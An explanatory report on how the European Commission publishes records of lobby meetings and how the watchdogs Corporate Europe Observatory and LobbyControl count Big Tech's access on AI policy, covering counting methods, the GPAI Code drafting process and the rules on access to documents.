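# European Commission lobby meeting records and watchdog counts of Big Tech access on AI

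## What the Commission must publish about its lobby meetings

The European Commission, the executive branch of the European Union, proposes EU laws and enforces many of them, so companies, trade associations and campaigners who want to change a law lobby its officials. EU rules call anyone who does this an "interest representative". Since December 2014 the Commission has published short records of the lobby meetings its most senior people hold, giving the date, place, official, organisation and subject. In January 2025 it extended this duty to all its managers and added minutes to the records.

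Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, use these records to measure how much access large technology companies get. Corporate Europe Observatory began work in 1997, according to its *25 years of CEO* (2022), and aims to expose and challenge corporations' privileged access to EU policymaking. Individual donors and foundations fund it, and it refuses money from corporations and EU institutions. Its *Who we are* lists foundations that gave money in 2024, including Adessium (€149,000), the Open Society Initiative for Europe (€129,570) and Reset (€70,167), whose declared goal is to stop Big Tech companies from profiting from public harm. LobbyControl has worked in Germany since 2005. Its *About Us* puts its 2024 income at about €2.06 million, mostly from membership fees and individual donations, with nothing from corporations or public bodies.

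Both groups are advocates. In their joint report, *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (LobbyControl, 2026), they call for "lobby firewalls" to keep Big Tech away from decisions on digital rights. That is a reason to check their interpretations, but much of their raw data is public, so anyone can redo the sums. They start with what lobbyists and officials have to publish, mainly declared budgets and meeting records, and sort it by company or sector. Then they request the papers behind particular meetings under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law. In *Commissioner Sefcovic's meeting with Google on 2025-01-30* (2025), LobbyControl's Bank filed one such request with the Commission's trade department and obtained the minutes of that meeting.

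Three texts recur in the lobbying on AI. The AI Act is the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. The GPAI Code is a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 that helps providers of general-purpose AI models comply with the Act. The Digital Omnibus is a set of November 2025 proposals to amend the AI Act, the data protection regulation (GDPR) and other digital laws.

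### From 400 officials to 1,500

The duty to publish began with two decisions the Commission adopted on 25 November 2014. *Commission Decision 2014/839/EU, Euratom* (2014) bound commissioners and their cabinets, which are their personal political staff. *Commission Decision 2014/838/EU, Euratom* (2014) bound directors-general, the civil servants who head departments. The Good Lobby (2024), a transparency group, put the number of people covered at about 400.

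In July 2024 The Good Lobby, Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and Transparency International EU wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asking for wider rules. The two watchdogs therefore campaigned for the data they now count. On 4 December 2024 the Commission replaced both decisions. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* now governs commissioners and their cabinets, and *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* governs management-level staff, from heads of unit up to the secretary-general. Both have applied since 1 January 2025.

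| | 2014 decisions | 2024 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Commissioners, cabinets, directors-general (about 400 people) | The same, plus all other managers down to head of unit (about 1,500 people) |
| Type of encounter | Bilateral only | No such limit |
| Minutes | Not required | Required for every covered meeting |
| Grounds for withholding a record | Sensitive commercial information, market stability, investigations and other protected interests | None |
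| Names of the people who came for the lobbyist | Only with their consent | Never |
| Deadline | Two weeks | Two weeks |

Read literally, the word "bilateral" meant that an official who met six companies at once before 2025 had no duty to record the meeting. The old clause on withholding also allowed officials to leave out meetings, so older data may have gaps that a reader cannot detect.

Under the current rules, a record lists the meeting's date, location and subject, the Commission official and the interest representative. The minutes repeat these details and add the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions. The Commission must publish both documents online within two weeks of the meeting. Neither decision sets a minimum length for minutes or a penalty for late or missing entries. In March 2025, Euronews (2025) found that some commissioners had not published their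 meetings or did not seem to have kept their lists up to date, and gave the foreign affairs chief, Kaja Kallas, as an example.

The ban on names covers the people who attend for the lobbyist and any Commission staff below management level. The only exception is a self-employed lobbyist registered under their own name. A reader learns that OpenAI came, but not whether it sent its chief executive or a junior policy adviser. The Commission chose this rule, and other EU bodies do it differently. The European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent authority not covered by these decisions, held a dinner meeting with OpenAI in Brussels on 28 January 2026. The minutes from EDPS (2026) name the guest as Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer.

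Officials may meet only lobbyists who have signed up to the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of interest representatives. An article of Decision 2024/3082 sets this rule for managers. For commissioners and their cabinets, the rule comes from the Commission's 2018 Code of Conduct, which Decision 2024/3081 mentions only in its preamble. The two decisions are otherwise nearly identical, but two differences affect the records. Managers publish their own meetings on their department's website, while commissioners publish both their own meetings and those of their cabinet. A manager's record must also state the manager's function, but a cabinet member's record needs only a name, so readers may have to look up whether the person was the head of cabinet or an adviser.

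### What counts as a meeting

Both 2024 decisions define a meeting as an encounter that either side organises to discuss making or carrying out EU policy or law. Emails, letters and position papers are not encounters, so they produce no meeting record. Speeches and panels at public events are also excluded, on the reasoning that the public already knows about them.

The exemptions take up more of the text than the definition. Spontaneous meetings are exempt, as are purely private or social ones, but neither decision explains what "spontaneous" means. A chance conversation over coffee at an AI conference presumably qualifies, but a chat that both people expected without saying so is harder to classify. In practice, the official decides whether a meeting was spontaneous.

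Meetings with the authorities of countries outside the EU, including their embassies, are also exempt, to protect the Union's international relations. This is a large gap for AI policy because American companies have sought their government's help against EU digital rules. According to the *Lobby League* report, Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta lobbyist, said in February 2025 that the company would turn to President Trump whenever it felt EU regulation discriminated against it. If US diplomats meet a commissioner to press for a softer AI Act, the Commission does not have to publish anything about the meeting. However, the exemption does not apply when a foreign government works through an intermediary, such as a hired consultancy, or through an office without diplomatic status.

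The exemption most relevant to technical subjects covers meetings held to make submissions in response to "direct and specific requests" from the Commission for factual information, data or expertise. The 2014 decisions had no equivalent. The exemption is sensible in that a regulator must be able to ask a company how its product works without treating the answer as lobbying. But the developers of large AI models hold much of the knowledge that regulators need. Suppose an official asks a developer how it tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and its staff come in to explain. That meeting needs no record, even if the explanation comes to include an argument about which tests the law should require. The words "direct and specific" ought to exclude a general invitation to share views, but the newer decisions name no one to check how officials apply them.

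Under a related exemption, the Commission need not publish meetings held as part of an administrative procedure under EU law, such as a formal investigation of a company. The records are therefore a poor guide to contacts over the enforcement of rules, although they do cover lobbying on their content.

Staff below head of unit, including many of the policy officers who prepare drafts, do not have to publish their meetings, and neither decision forbids them to meet unregistered lobbyists. Daniel Freund, a Green member of the European Parliament, welcomed the 2024 change as a great step forward but objected to this limit. In *Success for Lobby Transparency* (Freund, 2024), he asked for the registered-only rule to cover all staff who work on political matters. The watchdogs had gone further in their July 2024 letter, asking for it to cover all EU officials. For now, researchers have to find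 these staff's contacts with lobbyists by other means, as they do for group consultations such as the Commission's "reality checks".

### Where the records are

The Commission records its lobby meetings in an internal system called ATMOS. According to the European Commission's *Data Protection Notice* for that system, each record appears on the web page of the commissioner or department concerned and in the lobbyist's Transparency Register entry, which lists that organisation's Commission meetings. The full set is also available as XML and Excel files on data.europa.eu, the EU's open data site. Minutes appear only on the commissioners' and departments' pages, so someone can count meetings from the spreadsheet but has to check the individual pages to learn what was said.

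The Parliament, the Council and the Commission jointly run the Transparency Register under an agreement of May 2021, and nearly 13,000 organisations had signed up by April 2025. They declare their lobbying budgets, their staff and the policies that interest them. ATMOS takes the lobbyist's name for each meeting record from the Register, which makes it fairly easy to match a company's meetings with its declared spending. Companies appear under their registered names, so Amazon is listed as Amazon Europe Core SARL and Meta as Meta Platforms Ireland Limited.

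There is more reason to doubt the budgets than the names, because organisations fill in their own figures and the two watchdogs think too few staff check them. When the watchdogs drew up their 2026 ranking, 189 corporate entries listed spending of €1 million or more, and the watchdogs judged at least 16 of those figures implausibly high. They also suspect some large lobby groups of declaring too little.

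Two independent databases make the official data easier to use. LobbyFacts, the source for the watchdogs' 2026 ranking, tracks Register entries over time and flags odd figures. Its older entry *Climate Action Network Europe (CAN Europe)* lists the network's Register number, its lobbying costs over the years, 103 meetings with the Commission, and a warning that its declared 12.25 full-time lobbyists looked too high.

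The other database, Integrity Watch EU's *Commission Meetings*, comes from Transparency International EU. It goes back to November 2014 and lets users sort meetings by date, host, portfolio, subject and organisation. Since April 2025 it has included the managers' meetings, which complicates comparisons with earlier years. *New data, more corporate access?* (Kergueno, 2025) explains that Integrity Watch splits joint meetings into one row for each organisation present. It also notes that the Commission stopped sorting its meetings by topic in 2024, which leaves the free-text subject line as the main way to find meetings on AI.

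### One record, field by field

The record of a meeting between OpenAI and the Commission in autumn 2025 is detailed but easy to miss in a search. Agence Europe's *OpenAI calls on European Commission to better regulate competition in AI sector* reported the meeting based on the published schedule of Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition policy. Two trade outlets later quoted from the minutes.

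On 24 September 2025, political advisers from Ribera's cabinet met several people from OpenAI without the commissioner. Because of the ban on names, the minutes call OpenAI's attendees only "the interest representatives". PYMNTS's *OpenAI Tells EU Regulators They Should Facilitate Competition in AI Markets* quotes the subject line as "Competition policy and Digital Markets Act", the latter being the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The subject line does not mention AI, so anyone searching subject lines for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" would miss the meeting.

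The minutes supply the missing detail. Under main points, they record that OpenAI described its difficulties in competing with "entrenched companies" across connected markets, from cloud computing to apps. AppleInsider's *OpenAI complains to EU that Apple, Microsoft, Google may hamper growth* adds that the company gave its views on competition in AI-based services and urged regulators to be vigilant and to act before users became locked in. These accounts show what OpenAI wanted and roughly why. The cabinet members' response is less clear, because the rules call for positions and conclusions, and an official who mostly listens may not offer any.

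Minutes of joint meetings make it even harder to tell what each company argued. In May 2025 Werner Stengg, of technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen's cabinet, met Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI about the draft GPAI Code. The minutes were online about a week later, well within the deadline. *US tech giants ask European Commission for simplest possible AI code* (Kroet, 2025) cites them as showing that the companies wanted the code to be "as simple as possible". The position is clear, but it is attributed to all six companies together, and some may have pressed it harder than others.

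Other minutes contain hardly anything. In May 2025 Olivier Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory found that the published minutes of four meetings between industry groups and members of Commissioner Valdis Dombrovskis's cabinet were 21 to 39 words long. Three of the meetings were about "simplification", the Commission's programme of cutting back EU rules. Hoedeman asked for any fuller notes (*Comprehensive notes from recent meetings with industry lobbyists*, 2025). On the same day Hoedeman requested documents about 17 meetings that technology and media companies or their associations had held with the cabinet of Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice and consumers. Three of the 17 subject lines mentioned AI. The Commission missed its final deadline of 20 November 2025, then sent 19 files of briefings and emails, most of them redacted.

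## How to count Big Tech meetings on AI

In October 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published a count of the Commission's meetings with Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. They found 146 in the first half of that year, 58 of which touched on AI (Marinescu, 2025, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*). Producing such figures from the raw records means deciding which officials, dates and companies to include, which meetings concern AI, how to count meetings that several companies attended, and what to divide the total by. Other reasonable choices would have given quite different numbers.

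### Officials and dates

Most recorded lobbying happens below the level of commissioner. *Who has been lobbying the European Commission* (Kergueno, 2022) covers the 14,397 meetings published between 2019 and July 2022. Cabinet members attended 10,437 of them, commissioners 3,474 and directors-general 1,767. A count of commissioners' meetings alone would have missed about three-quarters of the total. The three figures add up to 1,281 more than 14,397, presumably because officials of different ranks sometimes attended the same meeting.

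Meeting counts from different dates are hard to compare, mainly because the duty to publish widened in January 2025. For Transparency International EU, Kergueno counted 5,813 meetings between the start of the new Commission in December 2024 and early April 2025, against 2,183 over a similar stretch of the previous mandate. *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026) reports that the total had reached 27,523 by 27 April 2026, more than in the whole of von der Leyen's first five-year term. Kergueno attributes this to the wider rules, an explanation that is easily left out when the figure is quoted. Many of the newly covered managers used to meet lobbyists without publishing anything, so the higher count does not mean that lobbying has surged.

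The European Parliament's figures have a similar break. After the "Qatargate" bribery scandal, Parliament required all its members (MEPs) and their assistants to publish their meetings. They logged 63,518 meetings in less than two years, almost as many as in the entire previous term.

A fairer way to measure a trend is to follow the same rank of official throughout. Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026) does this for cabinet members, who have had to publish their meetings since 2014. LobbyControl quotes its findings that cabinets had more meetings with companies in 2025 than in any earlier year, and that the NGO share of cabinet meetings fell from 22% under the first von der Leyen Commission to 16% under the second. These figures are much better evidence that business access has grown, though part of the rise may consist of group meetings, which cabinets did not have to record before 2025.

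The watchdogs' own figures have the same problem. An earlier LobbyControl briefing counted 659 meetings between the ten largest digital companies and high-level officials since December 2019, or one every two working days. In the first half of 2025, just five companies had 1.17 meetings per working day. Whether access more than doubled depends on which officials the later count includes. The 2025 report, as quoted by the technology site 9to5Mac, refers to "high-level European Commission staff", which before 2025 could only mean commissioners, cabinets and directors-general. If the phrase still means that, most of the increase is probably real, but if it now includes heads of unit, much of the increase may come from the new rules. Press accounts of the report do not make clear which meaning applies, but anyone can check by sorting the five companies' meetings by the official's rank.

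### Which companies count

Limiting the count to five companies makes it easy to repeat, but it leaves out some of the most important AI developers and so does not cover the whole AI industry's meetings. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) lists OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic among the American companies with the most Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026.

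Trade associations are harder to classify. DOT Europe has Big Tech companies on its board, and the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called for the EU to suspend the AI Act. A count that excludes these groups misses any lobbying Big Tech does through them. But DigitalEurope, for example, also represents many other firms, so counting all its meetings as Big Tech's would exaggerate the total. Association meetings are numerous enough to affect the result. In a June 2026 count of meetings with MEPs, The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* gives 458 for the five companies and 101 for the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. The simplest solution is to report associations on a separate line.

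The October 2025 report counted lobbying spending by 733 registered organisations, including trade associations, but meetings for only five companies. *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the tech industry spends about €151 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, more than 50% above the level of four years earlier. Dividing that sum by the five companies' 146 meetings would not give a meaningful cost per meeting.

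### Which meetings are "on AI"

Researchers now have to identify the Commission's AI meetings by their subject lines. Corporate Europe Observatory used this method on the Parliament's records while the AI Act was under negotiation. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) used 35,287 meetings that the Parltrack project had collected from the Parliament's website on 16 January 2023. It counted a meeting as "on AI" if the title or "related" field mentioned AI, a similar phrase in any language, or AIDA, the Parliament's committee on AI. This produced 1,012 meetings with 551 different lobbyists.

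Schyns then sorted the meetings by type of lobbyist. Companies had 391 and trade associations 174, together 56% of the total. Academics, think tanks and civil society groups had 257, public bodies had 154, and 36 could not be classified. Schyns points out that the data had large gaps. At the time, only the MEPs in charge of a bill for the Parliament or for their political group had to report meetings, and some did so only after Corporate Europe Observatory contacted them. The far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings on AI.

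The 56% covers all business, and Big Tech made up a small part of it. Google had the most meetings of any lobbyist, with 28, while Microsoft had 14 and Meta 10. Amazon and Apple were not in the top ten, so they had at most nine each. Together, the five companies had at most about 7% of the meetings on AI. The top ten also included Siemens, Bosch, Huawei and three civil society groups, the most active of which was the European consumer organisation BEUC, with 18 meetings.

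In a November 2023 press release, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 86% of the meetings high-level Commission officials held on AI that year were with "corporate interest". For MEPs the share was 66%. *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, a Social Europe article by the group's campaigner Bram Vranken, compares the 66% with the earlier 56%, which it dates to 2019–22. The press release and the article give only percentages, not the number of meetings.

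The missing numbers also make the rise from 56% to 66% hard to judge. If Schyns had left public bodies out of the earlier count, the business share would have been 565 out of 858, also 66%. There is no sign that the group changed its categories between the two counts, but such a change could produce the whole increase. Anyone who publishes a share should therefore also publish the number of meetings in each category.

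These percentages are also easy to mistake for Big Tech's share, and Corporate Europe Observatory's own wording has sometimes added to the confusion. In December 2023, its *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* described how the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had travelled to Europe to meet policymakers, and said that this "resulted in" the 86%. But the 86% covers every company and trade association that discussed AI with senior officials, including European companies that wanted different things from the Act. Similarly, the group's *Big Tech takes EU lobby spending to an all time high* (2021) cites 270 high-level Commission meetings as evidence of Big Tech's privileged access, although a quarter of them were not with industry lobbyists.

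In the 2025 count, AI came up in 58 of the 146 Commission meetings, or 40%, though it may have been one topic among several. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* adds that AI regulation and the industry code of practice were often on the agenda. Another 23 mentions concerned data centres and cloud services, which companies need to train and run AI models. If none of those 23 overlapped with the 58, including them would raise the AI share to 55%.

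Searching subject lines for "AI" alone also misses relevant meetings, such as OpenAI's with Ribera's cabinet in September 2025. A careful search would include "GPAI", "code of practice" and "Digital Omnibus", and the French and German abbreviations "IA" and "KI". It would also match whole words only, because the letters "ai" occur in "maintenance" and "fair trade". Some of the extra terms will also return meetings that had little to do with AI, since the Digital Omnibus, for example, also covers data protection. Detailed minutes can settle doubtful cases.

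### Meetings with several companies

The company figures in the October 2025 report add up to more than the totals. The table combines Marinescu's figures for the Commission and the Parliament.

| January to June 2025 | Commission | Parliament | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 43 | 49 | 92 |
| Meta | 27 | 63 | 90 |
| Google | 35 | 47 | 82 |
| Apple | 29 | 47 | 76 |
| Microsoft | 36 | 34 | 70 |
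| Sum of the five | 170 | 240 | 410 |
| Total in the report | 146 | 232 | 378 |

Joint meetings are the most likely reason that the company figures add up to more than the total. A meeting with two of the companies counts once in the total but twice across the company figures. Werner Stengg's meeting on the draft GPAI Code in May 2025 included four of the five, so it would count once in the total and four times in the column above it. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025* describes Apple as having taken part in 29 of the 146 meetings, which is consistent with this. None of the press accounts explains the gap, so this is an inference.

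If joint meetings explain the gap, its size gives a rough idea of how common they were. The Commission figures differ by 24, which could mean 24 meetings with two companies each, or as few as six with all five. Roughly 4% to 16% of the 146 meetings would then have been joint, not counting those where only one Big Tech company attended, alongside outsiders such as IBM.

Both ways of counting are legitimate. The total of 146 is the number of meetings officials held with Big Tech, while Amazon's 43 is the number that one company attended. It is misleading to add up the company figures and present 170 as the number of meetings, or to compare totals from sources that treat joint meetings differently. Integrity Watch EU splits joint meetings by organisation, so its 27,523 "meetings" are probably attendances, and the number of separate meetings would be lower.

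Neither method shows how much attention a company got. Euronews looked at Amazon's meetings with MEPs and found that one, with the German conservative Axel Voss, was a discussion of copyright and AI with a wider group of companies. Another was part of an event held by a German region, with speakers from two broadcasters. A simple count treats each of these the same as a private meeting with a lawmaker.

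### What to divide by

The watchdogs divided their totals by working days. A rate of 1.17 for 146 Commission meetings implies about 125 working days in the half-year. On that basis, Big Tech discussed AI with the Commission 0.46 times per working day, or roughly every other day, and met MEPs 1.86 times. Adding the 1.17 Commission meetings and 1.86 MEP meetings per day gives 3.0, which explains why MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) quotes "an average of three lobbying meetings a day" while other outlets reported just over one.

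These rates combine five companies' meetings with a large number of officials. The average company attended 34 Commission meetings in six months, about one every four working days. Judging whether Big Tech got more access than others requires a comparison with all Commission meetings. Between December 2024 and April 2026, Integrity Watch EU logged about 1,600 a month, or some 9,700 per half-year. The five companies' 170 attendances would be just under 2% of that, or a larger share if the watchdogs' count left out meetings with lower managers. Two per cent gives a very different impression from "more than one meeting a day", though it is still a lot for five of the more than 17,000 organisations in the Transparency Register.

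Comparing meetings per registered organisation is difficult because the result depends on which country each company is assigned to. Kitson reports that the Dutch trade publication Emerce found American companies averaged 5.5 Commission meetings each between 2025 and September 2026, against 2.4 for European ones. American companies made up 9% of the companies but had 19% of the meetings. Kergueno notes that organisations may register under a subsidiary's address, so Google appears in the Register as Irish. When Emerce left out American groups with a European address, such as Google, Amazon and Meta, the American lead shrank from 2.3 times as many meetings per company to 1.6 times.

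Averages also hide how unevenly the meetings are spread. According to Kergueno, 500 organisations account for 47% of all Commission meetings under the current mandate, and 84 of the 100 with the most access represent corporate interests. NGOs make up 27% of the Register but took part in only 16% of the meetings.

### The Financial Times count and errors in the records

In October 2026 the Financial Times published a count of companies' meetings with both the Commission and the Parliament since the European elections of June 2024. Andersen (2026) gives the main results in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*. Google and its subsidiaries had 302 meetings, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any European company. Of Google's meetings, 22 (about 7%) were on the Digital Omnibus.

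The environmental group WWF had more meetings than any of them, with 431, and the campaign group Transport & Environment had 410. But companies and trade associations accounted for more than 63% of all meetings with registered organisations. Business lobbying is spread over thousands of companies and associations, while a few large NGOs each hold many meetings. A ranking of single organisations can therefore make NGOs look dominant even though business as a whole has far more access.

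Rankings also depend on which officials and dates a count covers. Airbus came first in Table.Media's count of cabinet meetings. In the watchdogs' figures for early 2025, Amazon led with 92 meetings across the two institutions, ten more than Google. Over the Financial Times's longer period, Amazon had 63 fewer than Google. That period also spans the January 2025 change, so the count for its first six months includes no meetings with the Commission's lower managers.

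The newspaper described its figures as estimates. It had compared the Transparency Register with the two institutions' meeting records and found errors and incomplete entries, so its journalists went through the material by hand and checked some of the results. Andersen does not list the errors, but Kergueno describes one that affects any such count. MEPs can enter an organisation's name however they like, and only slightly more than half consistently use the official one. Transparency International EU, for example, has been entered as "Transparency EU" and "TI Europe", which a search for its registered name would miss.

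The same problem may also affect the newspaper's finding that MEPs had about 29,000 meetings with organisations not in the Register. MEPs are free to meet unregistered lobbyists, so many of these organisations are surely unregistered, but some could be registered ones listed under a misspelt or shortened name. Commission records largely avoid this problem because they use standard names. The Commission figures in a combined count are therefore more reliable than Parliament's, and it helps to report the two institutions separately.

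## How to find the contacts that the records leave out

Even a perfect count covers only the meetings that officials have to publish. Much of the lobbying on AI rules since 2024 has gone through other channels, including drafting workshops, invitation-only consultations, papers sent to national ministries and pressure from the US government. The two watchdogs traced these contacts by interviewing insiders, obtaining confidential papers and filing access-to-documents requests. Anyone can file the same requests, but readers have to take the interviews largely on trust.

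### The GPAI Code workshops

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argues that Big Tech had structural advantages in the drafting of the GPAI Code. Its evidence comes from interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and lobby papers that companies had not made public, rather than from a count of meeting records.

Meeting records would have been little help, because the 13 experts the Commission appointed in September 2024 to write the Code had no duty to publish their meetings. A company that lobbied the experts presumably left no meeting record unless a Commission manager also attended.

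More than 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part. The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge of the process, approved nearly 400 organisations. They commented on successive drafts and attended plenaries and working groups, which the experts chaired. Companies that develop large AI models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Nearly half of the companies on the reported list of invitees, 15 in all, were from the US. They included all five Big Tech companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. The list also included European developers such as Mistral AI.

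The other 350 or so organisations had no access to these workshops and, according to insiders, did not receive the minutes the organisers had promised to share. For the larger meetings, they had to submit questions beforehand through Slido, an online tool where other participants could vote for the questions they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could not unmute themselves or write comments during a meeting, only react with emojis. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

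Civil society groups had one workshop of their own, after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a fundamental rights organisation, said officials told the groups at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. But the 350 also included European companies and academics, so the main divide was between model developers and everyone else, including other businesses.

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right about the numbers. If 15 companies made up nearly half the provider list, a little over 30 of the nearly 400 organisations were providers, or less than a tenth. But the providers could talk to the drafters directly, which mattered more than their number. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen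 as a compromise, because the Commission gave developers direct access and also included civil society, which the AI Act did not require.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted by Kroet in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, denied any "structural favouring" and said everyone could take part on equal terms, "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to providers. A better defence would be that the Code is written for model developers, and its drafters needed to know what these companies could realistically do. This would justify separate workshops, but not withholding the minutes from everyone else.

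Near the end of the drafting, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had also had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had been a senior Commission official until earlier that year, but they give no source for either claim. The first claim can be partly checked because the records should include any bilateral meetings with managers, but they would not show early access to a draft.

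### The consultants who helped run the process

MLex's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* reported that outside consultants would manage the drafting process. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told the watchdogs that the consultants collected questions for meetings and reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. The consultants could therefore affect what the drafters read, and the Commission's meeting records don't cover their own dealings with AI companies.

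All three had ties to companies that the Code covers. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its AI assistant, Copilot, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, when Wavestone was already working on the Code. Accenture, which describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had bought Intellera in April 2024. All five Big Tech companies were corporate members of CEPS. Corporate members pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year and can contribute to CEPS's research priorities.

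It is less clear whether these ties amount to a conflict of interest. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the watchdogs consulted, said that they "could compromise" the consultants' interests but did not automatically create a conflict. He thought it important to know whether the consultants had declared their ties, and whether the Commission had accepted or checked them. The Commission did not answer the watchdogs' follow-up questions, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

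In June 2025 the groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the complaint was about Wavestone and Intellera. The groups argued that the Commission should have rejected both companies because they had a commercial interest in the rules. The Commission's own tender had ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the work.

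The Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on this complaint, so the conflict of interest remains an allegation. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reports that in spring 2026 Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho listed three ongoing inquiries on AI in the EU administration. None was about the consultants, though one deals with an MEP's complaint that the Code exempts some providers from the AI Act's rules on reporting energy use.

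### Dialogues and reality checks

For the Digital Omnibus, the Commission relied partly on two newer kinds of consultation. In an implementation dialogue, a commissioner meets invited stakeholders to discuss how existing rules could be simplified. Each commissioner must hold at least two of these a year. In a reality check, Commission staff ask invited "practitioners" how the rules work in practice.

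The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposals, lists whom the Commission consulted. Three public consultations in spring 2025 drew 718 responses, and a later call for evidence drew 512. Virkkunen held implementation dialogues on data policy and cybersecurity, and McGrath held one on the GDPR, but none of these three dialogues was specifically about the AI Act. Between 15 September and 6 October 2025, Commission staff held several reality checks, which the document describes as focus groups with businesses and civil society on practical problems and compliance costs. The Commission also ran a panel for small companies, received position papers and held bilateral meetings.

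Corporate Europe Observatory's April 2026 report, *This is what corporate capture looks like!*, looks at who attended such events. The Good Lobby (2026) summarises the report's figures, which cover the Commission's whole simplification programme.

| | Business | Civil society |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings of the 13 commissioners involved, 2025 | 84% | 7.8% |
| Participants in implementation dialogues | 71.1% | 11.3% |
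| Participants in 22 reality checks | 79% on average | None in 8 of the 22 |

The share of business participants varied widely between reality checks. Seven of the 22 sessions were for business only, and three more had over 90% business participation. If 79% is a simple average across the sessions, business made up roughly 63% of participants in the other 12. Some of this imbalance follows from the format's purpose, because the companies that have to comply with a rule know best what compliance costs. They are less likely to know what the rule does for the people it protects, which matters if the Commission uses the sessions to decide what to cut.

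The table also shows that business dominated the commissioners' meetings at least as much as the new formats. The comparison is rough because it sets shares of meetings against shares of participants, but it suggests that the main problem with reality checks is their secrecy. A reader can look up a commissioner's meetings and work out the business share, but has to request the attendance list of a reality check.

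The 71.1% and 79% figures are not specific to digital rules. Other dialogues in the programme dealt with farming, defence, high-speed rail and many other subjects. The Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, held five reality checks for the Digital Omnibus in September 2025, so even if all five were among the 22, they made up less than a quarter. Quoting 79% as the business share of consultations on the AI Act would be a mistake.

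The Good Lobby describes reality checks as exempt from the Commission's standard transparency rules but does not give the legal basis. They appear to fit the definition of a meeting, because the Commission organises them to discuss how EU law works. The most likely legal basis is the exemption for submissions that answer the Commission's "direct and specific requests" for facts or expertise. Alternatively, staff below head of unit, who have no duty to publish, may run the sessions. Both explanations are inferences, and the first would be hard to apply to any session in which companies proposed changes to the law.

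Reality checks do not have to be secret. The competition department publishes the conclusions of its own online, according to the European Commission's website. Even when a meeting is exempt, people can request documents about it, because the preamble to Decision 2024/3082 (European Commission, 2024) preserves the right of access to documents.

### Lobbying by and through governments

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the GPAI Code. The Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to a Bloomberg report that the watchdogs cite. The meeting records do not cover such contacts, so the public learned of the letter from the press. Kroet reports that a Commission spokesperson then confirmed it.

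The Commission's records do not cover companies' contacts with national ministries. Companies have reason to lobby national governments, because their representatives sit on the AI Board, which had to approve the Code alongside the Commission, and their ministers negotiate EU laws in the Council. The watchdogs learned about some of these contacts from papers that lobbyists had sent to governments. Google and Microsoft had sent confidential papers on the Code to member states, and the employers' federation BusinessEurope had sent one to the Swedish ministry responsible for AI policy, in which it called copyright the "make or break" chapter.

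The papers also show, as a list of meetings could not, that Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that "large-scale, illegal discrimination" should move from the Code's mandatory list of risks to its optional one. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the two companies coordinated. They may instead have copied the same trade association's draft, which would still be a form of joint lobbying. The Code's third draft made the change.

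To get papers held by a national government, a researcher usually has to use that country's freedom-of-information law, because a request to the Commission covers only documents the Commission holds. Compiling a full record therefore takes a lot of work, since there are up to 27 governments to ask.

### Requesting documents

Under Regulation 1049/2001, the Commission has 15 working days to answer a request, and in exceptional cases it can take 15 more. Applicants who get no answer or a refusal can ask the Commission to review the decision by filing a "confirmatory application". After that they can complain to the Ombudsman. Three requests on AsktheEU, a website that publishes applications and replies, show how this works in practice.

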